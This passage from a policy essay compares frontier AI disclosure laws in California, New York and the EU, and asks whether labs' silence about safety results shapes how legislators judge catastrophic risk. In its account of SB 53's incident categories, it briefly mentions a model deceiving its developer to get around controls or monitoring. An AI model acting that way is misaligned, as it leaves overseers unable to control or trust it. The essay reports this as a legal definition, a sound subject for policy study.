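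### What labs must disclose

Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first law of its kind in the United States. By October 2026, New York and Illinois had followed, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and, according to Davis Polk's summary, will require developers to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents. The EU's AI Act also regulates general-purpose AI, and a voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply.

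| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | For new models since August 2, 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| Labs must publish | A safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of its risk assessments and their results | Detailed risk management documents | A summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where these help to assess or reduce risk |
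| Labs must tell officials | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Serious incidents; under the code, full safety frameworks and model reports |
| Labs may withhold from the public | Trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same | Business secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |

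California and New York make more safety information public, while the EU sends most of it to the European Commission's AI Office. European officials could therefore become much better informed than European voters, who will mostly see what labs choose to publish or the summaries the code requires.

California's SB 53 also keeps some safety information between labs and officials. An earlier version would have made labs publish their risk assessments for models they use internally. The final version only requires them to send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Legislators get an annual report that aggregates safety incidents without naming companies. The first was not due until 2027, although officials may share individual incident reports with the legislature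 sooner.

Labs also don't have to report every frightening failure to California as a critical safety incident. The law lists four kinds of incident, and three of them require a death, an injury or harm from an actual catastrophe. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. Since nobody reported deaths or injuries from the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if it met this last definition.

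The redaction rule could make silence easier to notice. A lab that redacts a document it must publish has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Milgrom's argument depends on readers being able to detect withholding, and the rule gives them at least part of that ability. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so a lab can still offer reassurance without showing its evidence.

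Governor Kathy Hochul gave practical reasons for New York's RAISE Act. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, quotes her as saying that it would create a shared standard "as the federal government lags behind". The final law requires less of companies than the legislature's version, a change Andrews attributes to pressure from the technology industry. Hochul wrote in a memorandum that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both explanations may be true. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

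### Private beliefs and public reasons

These documents don't prove what any policymaker privately believes. A policymaker who fears extinction may talk about broken promises because colleagues will find that easier to support. One who thinks the danger is exaggerated may still sign a letter about it because constituents are worried, or vote for a disclosure law because it is milder than the alternative.

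Surveys can get closer to private beliefs, especially if officials answer anonymously. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local US officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Support for government oversight grew among Republicans between the two surveys and became a majority view. The increase shows that officials' opinions can change quickly. But local officials have little power over AI labs, and the surveys weren't about what labs withhold. They also predate nearly all the incidents and laws described here.

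A better test would be to ask legislators in confidence, before and after a closed briefing on unpublished results, how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Comparing their answers with those of colleagues still waiting for the briefing would show how the silence had affected their estimates. A government that briefs its legislators in batches could run this test cheaply by choosing the order at random.

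### Does silence keep catastrophe off the agenda?

The policymakers who send letters or file lawsuits are those who noticed a company's silence and objected to it. Others may do nothing because they have seen no convincing evidence of danger, and companies' silence could be one reason they haven't seen any.

California's earlier and much stricter bill, SB 1047, gives this idea some support. It would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, objected in August 2024 that it focused on hypothetical dangers that had little scientific evidence behind them. Newsom vetoed it the next month, writing that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but that any solution "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

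Labs had much of the relevant evidence. Publishing their private test results would have made it harder to call the danger unproven if the results were alarming, and would have strengthened Newsom's case against the bill if they were reassuring. He had other objections, including that the bill ignored smaller models and might give people a false sense of security, so better evidence might not have changed his decision.

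Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. After the veto, California chose to require more evidence through a disclosure law. This was a sensible response to ignorance, but the labs' silence, which helped produce the law, may also have helped them avoid stricter rules.

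A hypothetical legislator shows how both could happen. She supports disclosure rules if she thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 5 percent, and strict safety standards if she thinks it is above 20 percent. Her estimate starts at 10 percent and rises to 14 when a lab refuses to publish its tests, so she still supports only disclosure rules. An alarming report would have raised her estimate to 25 percent and led her to support strict standards, while a reassuring one would have lowered it to 3 percent and ended her support for disclosure rules.

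Recent proposals in Congress are consistent with the idea that alarming disclosures lead to stricter rules. In June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft bill that would suspend state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). But their draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including those that make labs publish their safety tests. The two proposals came from different chambers, so the senators might have wanted stricter rules even if OpenAI had never disclosed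 the break-in.
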